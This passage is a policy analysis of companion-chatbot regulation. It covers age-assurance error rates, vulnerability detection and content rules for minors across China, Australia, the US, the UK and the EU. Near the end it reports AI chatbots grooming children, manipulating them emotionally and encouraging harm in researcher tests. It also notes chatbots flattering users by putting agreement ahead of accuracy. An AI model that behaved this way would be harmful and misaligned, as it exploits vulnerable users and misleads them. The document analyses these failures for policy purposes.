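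California exempts a voice device only if it works as a speaker and voice assistant, does not sustain a relationship across interactions, and does not produce output likely to cause an emotional response. Bass, Berry & Sims summarises the exemption as covering digital assistants and home management devices, but the text is narrower. A talking toy that greets a child by name and asks about yesterday's bad dream fails the last two conditions. An ordinary smart speaker might also fail them once its maker adds long-term memory and a friendlier voice, even though the legislators wrote the exemption with smart speakers in mind.

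### The removal of personas in China

China has already tested a rule based on emotional interaction on a large scale. Doubao, made by ByteDance, and Qwen were the country's two largest consumer AI apps, with about 345 million and 166 million monthly users in March 2026, according to Just Security. Both were general-purpose assistants that also let people create characters and talk to them. In early July the two companies said they would close this feature around 15 July, when the measures took effect. Tencent's Yuanbao had closed its version on 30 June. All three kept their general assistants.

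The companies had a strong reason to remove the characters. Under the measures, a provider must carry out a safety assessment when it adds human-like interaction to an existing service, and again when the service reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Without the characters, a company could argue that its service was an ordinary assistant that the measures did not cover.

Users had about ten days' notice. On the social platform Rednote, some mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives or partners and trained over years to speak in the person's voice. Others were angry at losing a character they had come to see as a lover after two years of daily conversation. Some parents who had worried about how much their young children used companions were relieved. Just Security does not measure how common each reaction was, and people who lost a character are more likely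 to post than people who did not.

The measures require providers to let users copy and delete their chat history. A copy may preserve the conversations, but it can't preserve the character, which also depends on the provider's model and instructions. Before the Chinese closures, Fraser and colleagues argued that regulators and providers should introduce restrictions gradually and with adequate notice, because users may suffer when a companion disappears. Ten days is very short notice for someone who has talked to a simulated parent for years.

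ByteDance directed Doubao users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app. Just Security cites a *Beijing Daily* investigation that found only four characters remained in Maoxiang after a user switched on the mode for minors: a physics teacher, a homework helper, an English teacher and a classical Chinese tutor. ByteDance has in effect chosen to offer children teaching but not companionship. Smaller companion apps also kept running, and Just Security warns that users may move to them.

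The closures show that such a rule can quickly separate tools from companions, at least where the companion is a distinct feature with its own menu. They are much weaker evidence that the rule protects people who confide in an assistant, because a lonely teenager who lost a custom character on 15 July could continue the same conversation with Doubao's standard assistant the next day.

### Exemptions and lobbying in the United States

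Companies can also try to change which systems a bill covers before it passes. *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes the "lobbying blitz" that SB 243 and the stricter AB 1064 set off in California. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to SB 243 exempted smart speakers and video games and replaced independent audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some support as a result.

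In early 2026, bills in several states included a more consequential exemption, for chatbots housed within another service. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared bills in Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho, all similar in structure to a law Oregon had just passed, and found the exemption in every bill except Georgia's. Transformer pointed out that this could exempt popular chatbots from Meta and Google. A teenager could then have legal protection when using a standalone app but lose it when having the same conversation with the same model inside a social network.

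Google supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing in March. Critics saw coordination behind the bills. Marjorie Connolly of the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies, said that lobbyists supply whole bills and use other groups to make it look as if the bills have local support. Sam Hiner of the Young People's Alliance feared that legislators would think they had solved the problem while minors remained unprotected.

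Google did not respond to Transformer's questions about the exemptions or its part in writing them. The Chamber of Progress, an industry association whose members include Google and OpenAI, replied instead. Its vice president Koustubh Bagchi said he had not seen any model bill, and that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when it discussed individual provisions with lawmakers. The similar wording in six bills could come from a model bill or from Google making the same requests each time. The Chamber also argued that Hawaii's rules for minors could force companies to verify ages or collect too much data about users.

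Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* calls for a federal law that requires disclaimers, bans game-like rewards for minors and makes chatbots pause and direct users to help after questions about self-harm. But a company can support demanding duties like these while also seeking an exemption for its largest product.

Hawaii and Idaho enacted their bills, but Arizona's governor, Katie Hobbs, vetoed the one that reached her, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). Hawaii's is the only one of the twelve state companion laws in which Tobey and colleagues found no exceptions for business or other narrow uses, which suggests that the exemption in Hawaii's bill was removed before it became law.

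### Narrow or broad?

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the Washington technology policy think tank ITIF, recommends clear and distinct definitions with exceptions, and advises against age checks for all users. Such definitions make practical sense because few people become attached to a museum guide or a program that helps with tax forms, so reminders and reports for these products cost money and protect hardly anyone. Unclear definitions can also lead companies to remove useful features. SB 243 lets injured users claim at least $1,000 for each violation, and a company that can't tell whether its assistant counts as a companion may cut features to be safe. The Chinese companies did roughly that under a vague rule, and their users suffered much of the harm.

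The privacy group EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill* instead treats chatbots as products and would protect all users. Its premise is that chatbot makers should be responsible for injuries, just as a manufacturer is when its charger catches fire. On this view, a law should address a chatbot's dangers whether or not it is a companion. A broad law is also harder to evade. A provider can rename a companion as a coach or remove one of New York's three features, but it can't easily claim that a chatbot doesn't simulate conversation.

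The way people use chatbots supports broader coverage. *A view from DC*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that people often use all-purpose services as companions. Figures from eSafety's survey of Australian children imply that about 39% had used an assistant for personal or social reasons, nearly five times the share who had used a dedicated companion. "Personal or social reasons" includes a single request for advice, so the share who rely on an assistant emotionally must be smaller. Even so, a law limited to dedicated companions would probably miss many of the children it was meant to protect.

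How broad a law should be depends largely on what it requires. A notice that the user is talking to an AI and a referral to a helpline are easy to provide, and they are worth having in any chatbot that can hold a personal conversation. But if Congress combined the GUARD Act's ban for minors with a definition as wide as Colorado's, teenagers could lose access to homework help as well as companion chatbots. The stronger case is for applying basic duties broadly and stricter duties to systems that simulate affection or encourage a lasting attachment. Fraser and colleagues similarly propose regulating companionship features together with the capacity to produce harmful material, and extending the law to the platforms that distribute the models.

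## Identifying minors and other vulnerable users

A provider that must treat minors differently first has to identify which of its users are minors, usually without having seen them. Laws differ in how much effort they require, and every method misclassifies some users. Other vulnerabilities, such as grief or isolation, are harder to identify because they are not recorded on identity documents.

### What a provider has to know

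The least demanding standard is actual knowledge, under which a duty begins only when the provider knows that a particular user is a minor. California's SB 243 applies this standard to its break reminders, which Just Security describes as a duty towards "known minors". The standard can reward providers for not asking for users' birth dates, because a provider that doesn't ask is less likely to know which users are minors.

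Most of the twelve state companion laws go further. Tobey and colleagues report that "reason to know" a user is under 18 is enough to trigger these laws' stricter duties. This standard covers evidence the provider already holds. If a user mentions her ninth-grade teacher and her plans for turning 15, the provider arguably has reason to know she is a minor, although a court may have to decide whether that is still true if no employee has read the chat log. The standard also has an awkward side effect, because a company that builds an age predictor creates evidence about its users and so takes on duties that a competitor without one avoids.

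Colorado and Georgia remove that advantage by requiring providers to estimate users' ages with "commercially reasonable" methods. That standard normally takes account of cost and industry practice, so providers should have to do more as good methods get cheaper. Georgia requires age estimation only in proportion to the risk that users could reach features that may generate sexually explicit content. The provider of a homework bot without such features might not have to estimate ages in Georgia but still have to in Colorado. Connecticut's test depends on what a chatbot is foreseeably capable of, so a provider can skip sorting users by age only if its chatbot is safe enough to offer to all of them.

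Australia's codes base a provider's duties on the risk its product poses. Fraser and colleagues explain that the code covering chatbots requires a provider to write a risk assessment that considers its users' ages, how many of them are children, and how likely they are to encounter pornography or self-harm material. A high-risk service must check ages, control access and monitor whether its measures work. A medium-risk service can either check ages or reduce the risk of harmful output. A provider can therefore avoid age checks by making its product safer for everyone, which is a better incentive than the one an actual-knowledge standard creates.

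Acceptable age checks in Australia include facial age estimation, digital identity wallets and photo identification, according to CADE's *Australia expands age verification rules to AI chatbots*. Several large chatbot providers introduced age checks or content filters in response to the codes. Aylo, which runs Pornhub, blocked Australian users instead of checking ages on its free sites.

### How the methods work

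Self-declaration, in which the user types a birth date, is the cheapest method, but a child who wants the adult version can type a false date. A claim to be a minor is more reliable, since few adults have a reason to say they are 15. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) explains that anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 automatically gets the teenage version.

Facial age estimation software, trained on photographs of people of known age, analyzes features such as skin texture and bone structure in a selfie. It estimates the person's age or whether they are over a particular age limit. It does not need to identify the person, and the company can delete the picture as soon as it has the result.

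Australia's government funded a trial of more than 60 age assurance products from 48 companies. *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* (Australian Government, 2025) calls the technology practical and effective, but *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (Age Check Certification Scheme, 2025) reports frequent errors when systems estimate age from faces for people close to an age limit. The best systems were wrong by 1.3 to 1.5 years on average. At a gate for people aged 13 and over, seven systems together admitted 63% of 12-year-olds and turned away 24% of 13-year-olds. At a gate for those 16 and over, six systems admitted 73% of 15-year-olds and turned away 14% of 16-year-olds.

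The second set of figures overstates how well the technology performs, because the testers left out two systems that had performed consistently poorly at that gate. The trial's written summary is also more favourable than its data. It gives rejection rates of 8.5% at age 16 and 2.6% at 17, which are close to the rates measured for people a year older. It describes 11- and 12-year-olds as reliably rejected at the 13+ gate, although the systems let nearly half of the 11-year-olds through.

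Services can reduce such errors with a buffer, a range of estimated ages in which they don't rely on the software alone. In one of the trial's examples, a service for adults admits people who look 21 or over, refuses those who look under 15, and asks everyone in between for other proof of age.

The US standards agency NIST has published detailed figures for the age limit of 18, which matters most in chatbot laws. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) tested companies' age-estimation software on about eleven million government photographs, and they have since added newer systems. They measured results under several thresholds, including a "Challenge 25" rule, similar to the one some shops use for alcohol, in which people pass only if they appear to be at least 25. The results below are for a 2025 system from the age-checking company Yoti.

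| Estimated age needed to pass | Minors who wrongly pass | Adults who need a second check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 | 4.8% | 5.3% |
| 25 | 1.6% | 9.2% |
| 28 | 0.4% | 15.2% |
| 31 | 0.1% | 21.6% |

The figures for minors cover ages 13 to 17 and give more weight to the older ones. The figures for adults give equal weight to every age from 18 to 71. A chatbot's adult users are probably younger on average, so more of them would need a second check. A 20-year-old falls below every threshold in the table if the software judges their age correctly.

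The choice of software matters as much as the threshold. With a threshold of 25, the share of 17-year-olds who passed ranged from 2% to 52% across systems. The share also varied by sex and birthplace. Yoti's system passed 12% of 17-year-old girls born in East Asia but 2% of the boys.

Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* (2026) reports that these gaps are narrowing in the newest systems. However, a Guardian analysis of the Australian trial's data found the software less accurate for people of Indigenous or south-east Asian background, according to Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* (2025). The trial's final report had found no significant evidence of systematic differences between skin-tone groups. Both findings could be correct, because people with similar skin tones can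 have different ancestry.

The estimates are also unstable. Hanaoka and colleagues ran the software on daily self-portraits by the artist Noah Kalina, and nearly every system's estimates for consecutive days differed by more than a year on average. A 17-year-old who fails once may therefore pass on a later attempt if the service allows retries. NIST did not test retries, make-up or disguises.

A user's age can be predicted from behaviour without a photograph. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E* (2025) calls this age inference and lists signals such as electoral enrolment, school year, transaction history and patterns of device use. Some signals narrow a person's age considerably. For example, Australians can enrol to vote from the age of 16, so enrolment rules out younger children but does not prove that someone is 18. Other signals, such as being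 online late at night, are only weakly related to age. Chatbot providers mostly have these weaker signals, although users also tell chatbots a great deal about their lives.

Document checks compare the birth date on a passport or similar document with the age limit, and often compare the photograph with a live selfie. They are the most precise method when the document belongs to the user, but they fail when a child borrows someone else's, and they exclude adults who have none. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part F* (2025) therefore examines methods used in sequence, where a service asks for a document only if an easier check leaves the user's age in doubt.

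### What the error rates mean for ten million users

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, of whom 1 million are minors. Its age predictor correctly flags 90% of the minors and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. The teenage version then receives 900,000 minors and 450,000 adults, while 100,000 minors stay in the adult version. A third of the people in the teenage version are adults because the service has nine times as many adults as minors, so even a low error rate among adults produces many mistakes.

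Such a predictor typically gives each account a score, and the provider sets the score at which it treats the user as a minor. The middle row of the table is the example above, and the other two rows use invented but plausible rates.

| Setting | Minors caught | Adults flagged | Minors missed | Adults in teenage version | Adults as share of teenage version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lenient | 80% | 2% | 200,000 | 180,000 | 18% |
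| Middle | 90% | 5% | 100,000 | 450,000 | 33% |
| Strict | 95% | 10% | 50,000 | 900,000 | 49% |

Moving from the lenient to the middle setting protects 100,000 more minors but wrongly flags 270,000 more adults, or 2.7 adults for each extra minor. Moving from the middle to the strict setting wrongly flags nine more adults for each extra minor. The ratio rises because, to catch the last few minors, a provider has to flag people who look more and more like ordinary adults.

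The results also depend on the share of users who are minors. If only 200,000 of the 10 million users were minors, the middle setting would flag 180,000 minors and 490,000 adults, so 73% of the people in the teenage version would be adults. A predictor that works well on a homework app could therefore perform badly on a service for office workers.

Whether misidentifying nine adults per minor is acceptable depends on what happens to those adults. If they lose access to erotic role-play only until they verify their age with a selfie, the inconvenience is small. Under a law like the proposed GUARD Act, which would bar minors from AI companions entirely, the same mistake would lock an adult out of the service.

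### Age checks in ChatGPT and in Chinese apps

OpenAI started rolling out age prediction in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* listed account age, the times of day when a person is active, usage patterns and the user's stated age as signals. The company's current guidance, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics that people talk about. The system's prediction can override the birth date a user gave when signing up, and it can change later.

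When OpenAI moves an adult's account into the teenage version, the adult keeps the account and receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. Persona, an outside company, then asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country. Persona deletes these within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a birth date or an age estimate. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age predictions on that account.

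The best public evidence on the accuracy of OpenAI's system is a March 2026 report in The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, that it had classed minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases. The Decoder also reported that about 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week. If the 12% rate applied to all of them, about 12 million minors would have had the adult version. The system may have improved since then. The 12% figure also doesn't cover adults wrongly classed as minors, so it can't be used to estimate how many people in the teenage version are adults.

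This design corrects the error of treating adults as minors much better than the error of treating minors as adults. Misclassified adults have a reason to complain and a way to prove their age, while a minor whom the system missed has little reason to report the mistake. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* explains that only the teenager can complete the verification, so a parent who finds that a child's account has become an adult one too early has to persuade the child to give up the adult version. A provider that offers an easy appeal can therefore set a stricter threshold, since many of the adults it misclassifies will correct the error themselves.

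Identifying minors should be easier in China because it has a national identity system. Apps can require a phone number or identity number at registration, and games companies already use such checks to put children into a restricted mode. The checks identify the number's owner rather than the person using the phone, and Just Security reports that minors get around them by registering with an adult's number.

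Some apps do not fully use the system. The July 2026 privacy policy of Maoxiang, ByteDance's companion app, stated only that the app "may" require age verification. The app turns on its mode for minors when users identify themselves as underage, but otherwise leaves the choice to the user or a guardian. In practice, this is close to self-declaration, despite the national infrastructure behind it.

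### Objections on privacy and access

Age checks meant for children also collect data from adults, because a service cannot identify minors without checking everyone. ITIF opposes universal checks partly for this reason. Biometric Update's *Private, effective age verification is possible* (2025) quotes a warning from the Australian trial's own preliminary findings that some companies were building tools that would let regulators, police or coroners retrace how a person had verified their age, which meant collecting and keeping more data than necessary. In *Age Assurance Technology Trial final report released*, the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia called the trial's slogan of "private, efficient and effective" an aspiration rather than a fact.

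This objection is more serious for companion chatbots, because a leak that linked passports to chat histories would reveal who had confided what. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* (2026) describes a related complaint from adults who had to hand over more personal details because OpenAI had wrongly flagged them as minors.

Supporters answer that a service can learn someone's age without learning who they are. Most of the face-estimation companies in the Australian trial kept no images, and two could process them on the user's own device. Having an outside company do the check, as OpenAI does, also keeps identity documents separate from users' conversations. These designs limit the damage from a breach, but users usually cannot confirm that a company has deleted their picture. Regulators can reduce that problem by inspecting the companies and penalising those that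 keep data.

ITIF proposes a "child flag" that would avoid most age checks. Parents would mark a phone or computer as a child's when setting it up, and its operating system would pass that signal to apps and websites. Adults would not have to prove their age. But the flag is optional, so it protects only children whose parents turn it on, and a child with an old unmarked phone would pass for an adult. The flag is too weak to be the only signal, but it is a useful addition, and a provider that receives it can hardly deny having reason to know that the user is a minor.

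Critics of Australia's minimum age for social media also argued that exclusion harms marginalised young people most and cuts them off from places they need. Fraser and colleagues consider this less of a problem for chatbots, because the measures they studied still let minors use systems that have adequate safeguards or carry less risk. That reply applies to Australia's codes and to a teenage version of ChatGPT, but not to a ban on companions for all minors. It also does little for a 19-year-old whom the software estimates to be 16 and who has no passport to prove their age.

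### Vulnerability apart from age

Age is a convenient criterion for lawmakers because it applies to everyone and documents can prove it. But many people at risk are adults, and lawmakers have tried several ways to protect them.

China's measures require a provider's safety assessment to cover its protection of elderly users and the age structure of its user base, according to Just Security. China has 323 million people aged 60 or over, and more than half of them are "empty-nest" elderly, whose children have left home. The duties Just Security describes for minors are more concrete, such as getting parental consent for users under 14. For older users, the assessment requirement lets the provider decide what protection they need.

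Old age is also only a rough sign of vulnerability. Just Security cites a survey in which a third of Americans aged 50 to 80 had felt lonely in the past year, so most had not. It also cites research showing that even brief conversations with a chatbot can ease loneliness, especially among the most isolated older adults. The people most exposed to a manipulative companion may therefore be among those who benefit most from a good one, and a provider that simply restricted its service for them could do harm. Age checks can also mistake a child who registers with a grandparent's identity number for an elderly user, and the child might then receive protections designed for older adults instead of those designed for minors.

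American state laws mostly avoid deciding which adults are vulnerable. Some protections apply to everyone. Washington, for example, bars chatbots from claiming to be human to any user, while several other states apply that rule only to minors. Other protections depend on what the user writes, such as the crisis protocols that all twelve companion laws require. Neither kind requires a profile of the user, but someone who never mentions danger gets only the protections that apply to everyone, however dependent or isolated they become.

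The EU's AI Act comes closest to a legal definition of vulnerability. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation. The ban applies where the aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Because an effect is enough, a provider cannot defend itself just by showing that it meant no harm. However, a recently widowed man with a good income and no disability may be very easy to influence, yet he does not clearly fit any of the listed grounds. The ban also does not require providers to look for people who need help.

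Fraser and colleagues argue that any fixed list of vulnerable groups will be too narrow. They describe vulnerability as situational and relational, shaped by age, mental health, isolation, access to support, and the unequal power between a user and the company behind the chatbot. Following the legal theorist Martha Fineman, they treat it as something everyone experiences to different degrees at different times. For example, a casual user could become vulnerable after his wife's death without any change in his account details.

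This account fits the evidence on who becomes attached to chatbots. Fraser and colleagues report that loneliness is neither necessary nor sufficient for intense use, and that research gives little support to the stereotype of the socially deficient user. If the product can make someone more vulnerable, for example by encouraging them to withdraw from friends, the provider should test its own design as well as screen its customers.

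A legislator might object that a category that can include anyone is hard to enforce, since a company can check whether a user is under 18 but cannot look up whether someone is going through a difficult period. Fraser and colleagues leave a full plan for applying their concept to later work. For now, the concept is more useful as a reason to protect all users than as a test for classifying them. Providers could still respond to temporary vulnerability, as long as they treated it as a feature of the conversation rather than of the user.

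### Detecting vulnerability without a profile

Detection is much less reliable when the condition is rare. If 1% of the 10 million users in the earlier example are in acute distress in a given week, a detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else would flag 90,000 people who are in distress and 495,000 who are not. About 85% of its alerts would be mistaken. Fraser and colleagues note that OpenAI describes reliable detection as the bottleneck in its own system for responding to distress.

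So many false alarms would make severe responses hard to justify, but mild ones could still be worthwhile. Fraser and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could adjust its tone, pacing or emotional cues before it blocks anything. OpenAI's measures include switching a user in severe distress to a less emotive model. If the detector is wrong, the user briefly has a slightly less warm conversation. Mistakenly calling a relative or the police on the same evidence would be much more harmful.

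Several approaches need little or no profiling. Providers can make protections such as breaks and honest answers about being a machine the default for everyone. They can also let adults choose extra safeguards, as OpenAI does through optional safety settings. These settings leave the decision to the user, but people in the middle of a crisis may be the least likely to turn them on. Providers can also use simple measures such as session length, which is the basis of China's requirement for a break reminder after two hours. Timing a session does not require reading the conversation, but it cannot show whether the user is lonely or working on a long project.

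Other signs appear only in what the user writes. A provider could have software assess the current conversation, change the chatbot's behaviour for that session, and then discard the assessment. The software would still analyse intimate messages, but the chatbot has to process them anyway to reply. A lasting label such as "bereaved" or "depressed" is more dangerous. Companion apps already store personal facts to make conversation feel continuous, and a company could use the same label that prompts a gentler reply to decide when to offer a subscription. A law that requires providers to notice vulnerability should therefore also forbid them to use what they find for advertising, pricing or keeping people in the app.

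## Sexual, romantic and violent conversation with minors

A provider that has identified a user as a minor still needs to know which conversations to prevent. Sexually explicit conversation describes or shows sexual acts in text, speech or pictures. Romantic role-play need not be explicit. For example, a chatbot can act as a 14-year-old's boyfriend and tell her every night that it misses her. Violent and self-harm material ranges from a gory adventure story to advice on how to hurt someone. Most of the laws restrict some explicit material and the encouragement of self-harm, but few restrict romantic role-play itself.

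At least one large company set a similar limit. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, which prohibited describing sexual acts to a child in role-play but allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passage allowing such conversations after Reuters asked about it.

### Which laws cover which conversations

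| Law | Explicit sexual material | Romance without explicit material | Violence and self-harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia's codes | Yes, including text | No | Encouragement of self-harm or serious violence, instructions for either, and realistic images of extreme violence |
| California's SB 243 | Pictures, and telling a minor to take part in sexual acts | No | Suicide and self-harm only |
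| New York's 2025 law | No | No | Suicidal thoughts and self-harm only |
| UK's Online Safety Act, for chatbots within its scope | Pornographic images, but not text alone | No | Self-harm material most strictly, violent material less so |
| China's companion measures and general AI rules | Yes, for users of any age | Yes, through a ban on virtual partners for minors | Yes, for users of any age |

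Australia's *Consolidated Industry Codes of Practice for the Online Industry* (eSafety, 2025) defines "material" to include text and speech, so a written sex scene can count as restricted. High-impact violence covers only shocking images that are real or look real. This excludes a bloodthirsty written story, but material that encourages people to seriously injure or kill someone, or explains how, is still restricted. Self-harm material is restricted only if it encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or an eating disorder, so a chatbot can discuss self-harm sympathetically with a teenager without producing restricted material.

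RPC's *Ofcom publishes children's online safety codes and risk assessment guidance* explains that the UK regulator ranks harmful content in tiers, with pornography and material on suicide, self-harm and eating disorders in the top tier and violent content in the second. Services that allow top-tier material must use highly effective age checks to keep children away from it. According to Mondaq's *Chatbots and the UK's Online Safety Act*, Ofcom applies the same standard to sites and apps whose AI tools can generate pornography. However, the Act excludes text-only pornography, so a companion app that writes erotic scenes but makes no pictures may avoid the pornography rules altogether.

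SB 243 has a similar gap. Its wording covers only pictures of sexually explicit conduct and statements telling the minor directly to engage in it. A chatbot that writes an explicit scene with a 15-year-old about two invented characters has arguably done neither. Summaries tend to miss this gap. Fraser and colleagues, for example, describe the law as requiring reasonable measures to prevent chatbots from generating sexually explicit material for minors.

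The EU's AI Act has no comparable list of restricted material, but its ban on exploiting a person's age could apply to a companion chatbot that seriously harms a child through manipulation.

### The Australian codes step by step

eSafety's *Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code (Class 1C and Class 2 Material)* (2025) sets the rules for standalone companion apps. Social networks and messaging services have their own codes, which apply to a built-in chatbot if it simulates a friendship or an intimate partnership and could produce restricted material.

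The provider of a standalone app first works out whether its chatbot can generate restricted material. The app is not classed as a "high impact" AI service if its controls make that risk "immaterial". The regulator's guidance, eSafety's *Codes and Standards* (2025), treats the consequences of such material as almost always significant, so the risk is immaterial only if the chatbot is very unlikely to produce it. Few companion chatbots will pass this test. The guidance describes interactive services "such as virtual girlfriend apps" as more likely to be high-risk. Even general-purpose services with clear prohibitions, according to the guidance, usually carry some risk that users will get round them.

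The provider then rates the risk that Australian children will use the service to generate each of five kinds of material: online pornography, high-impact sexually explicit material, self-harm material, high-impact violence, and instructions for violence. It rates each risk as high, moderate or low, taking into account the number and ages of likely users, the service's purpose and the controls already in place. A service whose main purpose is to generate one of these kinds of material automatically gets a high rating for it. Providers had six months from 9 March 2026 to complete their first assessment, and they must keep a written record of their reasons.

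If the rating is high, the provider must check ages and control access before anyone can use the service or generate that kind of material, as far as technically feasible and reasonably practicable. Asking users their age is not enough by itself, though eSafety sets no minimum accuracy for the methods it accepts.

If the rating is moderate, a provider that chooses not to check ages must install systems that prevent the material, test the model regularly for that risk, and promptly fix any weaknesses. Under the code, companies that build on another firm's model and can't see or control all of it may rely on other safeguards instead. Many companion apps are in this position. If the rating is low, the provider doesn't have to check ages or take these measures.

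Suppose a virtual girlfriend app has many teenage users and a sexual-content filter that often fails. Its provider might rate the risk of explicit text as high, self-harm material as moderate and instructions for violence as low. It would have to check ages before allowing explicit text, and either check ages or prevent the output for self-harm material. It could meet both requirements without checking every user's age, by restricting the explicit mode to users who pass an age check and filtering self-harm material for everyone. A 15-year-old could then still use the virtual girlfriend, but without the explicit mode.

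This result arises because the rules regulate material. It will change somewhat when Australia's new duty of care begins, in late 2027 at the earliest. The amendment on chatbots that simulate intimacy and foster a child's dependence will cover some romantic role-play that isn't explicit.

The other weakness is that each provider grades its own risk and saves money by choosing a lower rating. A regulator can correct this only by checking the assessments. Under the code, eSafety cannot require an AI provider's first compliance report until March 2027, 12 months after the code took effect, though it can investigate and demand documents before then. If the codes end when the duty of care begins, that may happen less than a year after the first reports become available.

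### Effort in California, capability in Connecticut, relationships in China

California requires providers to take reasonable measures, so a company that builds a sound filter, tests it and repairs it is not necessarily in breach if one explicit picture gets through. This is fair to careful providers, but a family would have to show that the measures were unreasonable, and the company holds most of the evidence. The duty also applies only to users the provider knows are minors.

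Connecticut's standard is based on what the chatbot can foreseeably do. A parent or regulator could test this from outside the company by opening an account as a 14-year-old and talking to the chatbot. A company that knows its filter fails one time in twenty could hardly call another failure unforeseeable, even if it had spent heavily on the filter.

The difficulty is the word "capable", because almost any large language model can produce explicit text for a persistent or clever user. If a court counted every such possibility, the law would in effect ban providers from offering companions to minors in Connecticut. Providers could comply through good filters and regular testing if the court counted only what happens in ordinary use by a teenager. Much also depends on which harms a law lists. California's vetoed AB 1064 included erotic interactions and encouragement of self-harm, violence or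 drug use, which a provider can at least try to filter out. It also included putting agreement with the child ahead of accuracy, which all current chatbots do at times.

China regulates the role the chatbot plays. CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster's international channel, reports that providers may not offer "virtual intimacy" services, such as virtual relatives or romantic partners, to anyone under 18. For children under 14, they also need a guardian's explicit consent before providing any other human-like interaction. Of the three approaches, only this one clearly covers romance without explicit content. An inspector can check compliance fairly easily by looking at which characters an app offers to minors. ByteDance's Maoxiang appears to comply, as it keeps only teachers and a homework helper in its mode for minors.

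The ban also has drawbacks. As CGTN describes the rule, a 16-year-old may not talk to a simulation of her dead grandmother, even if her parents and a counsellor think it would help. A list of forbidden roles also works less well for a general assistant that has no menu of characters. If a teenager asks the assistant to act as her boyfriend and it agrees, she has a virtual partner that the company never decided to offer.

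The laws differ widely on that last conversation. If it stays affectionate and chaste, China's ban targets it, but Australia's codes and the content rule in California's SB 243 do not cover it. If it becomes explicit in writing, the Australian codes apply, but California's rule may still not. In Connecticut, whether the law applies depends on the statutory list and on whether the provider should have foreseen that its assistant would take part.

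### What eSafety found in four companion apps

On 16 October 2025 eSafety required Character.AI, Nomi, Chai and Chub AI to explain how they had protected children between July and September that year. It published the answers in March 2026 in *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*. All four agreed that unrestricted access to pornographic material, including sexual chats with companions, is harmful to children. None had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings, users' own statements of their age, or both.

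Their filters for sexual content varied much more. The main tool was a classifier, a program that labels a message as acceptable or not. A company can apply one to users' messages, the chatbot's replies, or both.

| Company | Checks for sexual content, July to September 2025 | What changed in Australia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Character.AI | Users' messages and replies on all relevant models, with stricter settings for under-18s | Age checks, and no chat for under-18s, from early 2026 |
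| Nomi | No check of users' messages on half of its models, including its own | Promised further age checks |
| Chai | No check of users' messages on 22% of its models, or of replies on one model hosted by another firm | No free access as of 8 March 2026 |
| Chub AI | No checks of messages or replies | Withdrew from the country |

eSafety gives two conflicting figures for Nomi's replies. According to its text, Nomi had no check for pornography on 33% of its models, but the description of the accompanying chart puts the share at 67%. In either case the gap included Nomi's main model. Nomi had seven employees and none of them worked solely on safety. Chai took no action when it found users below its minimum age.

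Chub AI blocked its adult characters in Australia from July 2025. Australians who searched for some companions then saw a message that the law restricted the content, with advice to use a VPN, which hides a user's location. The company did not check what its models produced and relied on choosing models it thought less likely to write adult content.

Character.AI's later changes are the strongest, because it checks ages and has removed the feature that minors were using. Chai's subscription will put off many children but doesn't establish anyone's age. The Australian codes accept credit card checks as age assurance, but a paid subscription through an app store is weaker evidence of age, since a child may be using a parent's account or a gift card. Nomi had only made a promise when the findings came out.

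eSafety presents Chub AI's withdrawal as following the notices. Its own detailed findings, however, date the withdrawal to 1 October 2025, about two weeks before eSafety issued them. The company may have known that a notice was coming, or it may have left because of the approaching codes. Either way, the case is weak evidence that the notices themselves changed its behaviour.

The findings rest on the companies' own answers, which eSafety did not test. They show whether a company had a filter but not how well it worked. None of the four gave eSafety a current numerical error rate. Chub AI had none, Nomi had stopped recording them, Chai described its tools' error rates only as high, medium or low, and Character.AI said its monitoring methods didn't produce one.

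### Tests by researchers posing as minors

Character.AI has the fullest set of filters on paper, but an outside test suggests that what happens in practice can be very different. ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, two American groups that campaign for children's online safety, published *Darling Please Come Back Soon* in September 2025. Adult researchers used accounts registered to children to talk to 50 Character.AI chatbots for a total of 50 hours. They recorded 669 interactions that they judged harmful, more than 13 an hour.

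| Type of harm | Interactions |
| --- | --- |
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation | 173 |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

The researchers chose the characters and steered the conversations, and the groups wanted tighter rules, so these figures do not show how often an ordinary teenager meets such material. Their categories are also broad. But the test was well suited to checking whether the protections on a child's account could fail in normal conversation, and they failed many times. Character.AI told eSafety that it was running classifiers on all its relevant models in the quarter the study came out. Regulators should therefore give little weight to a provider's claim that it has a filter unless the provider also supplies test results.

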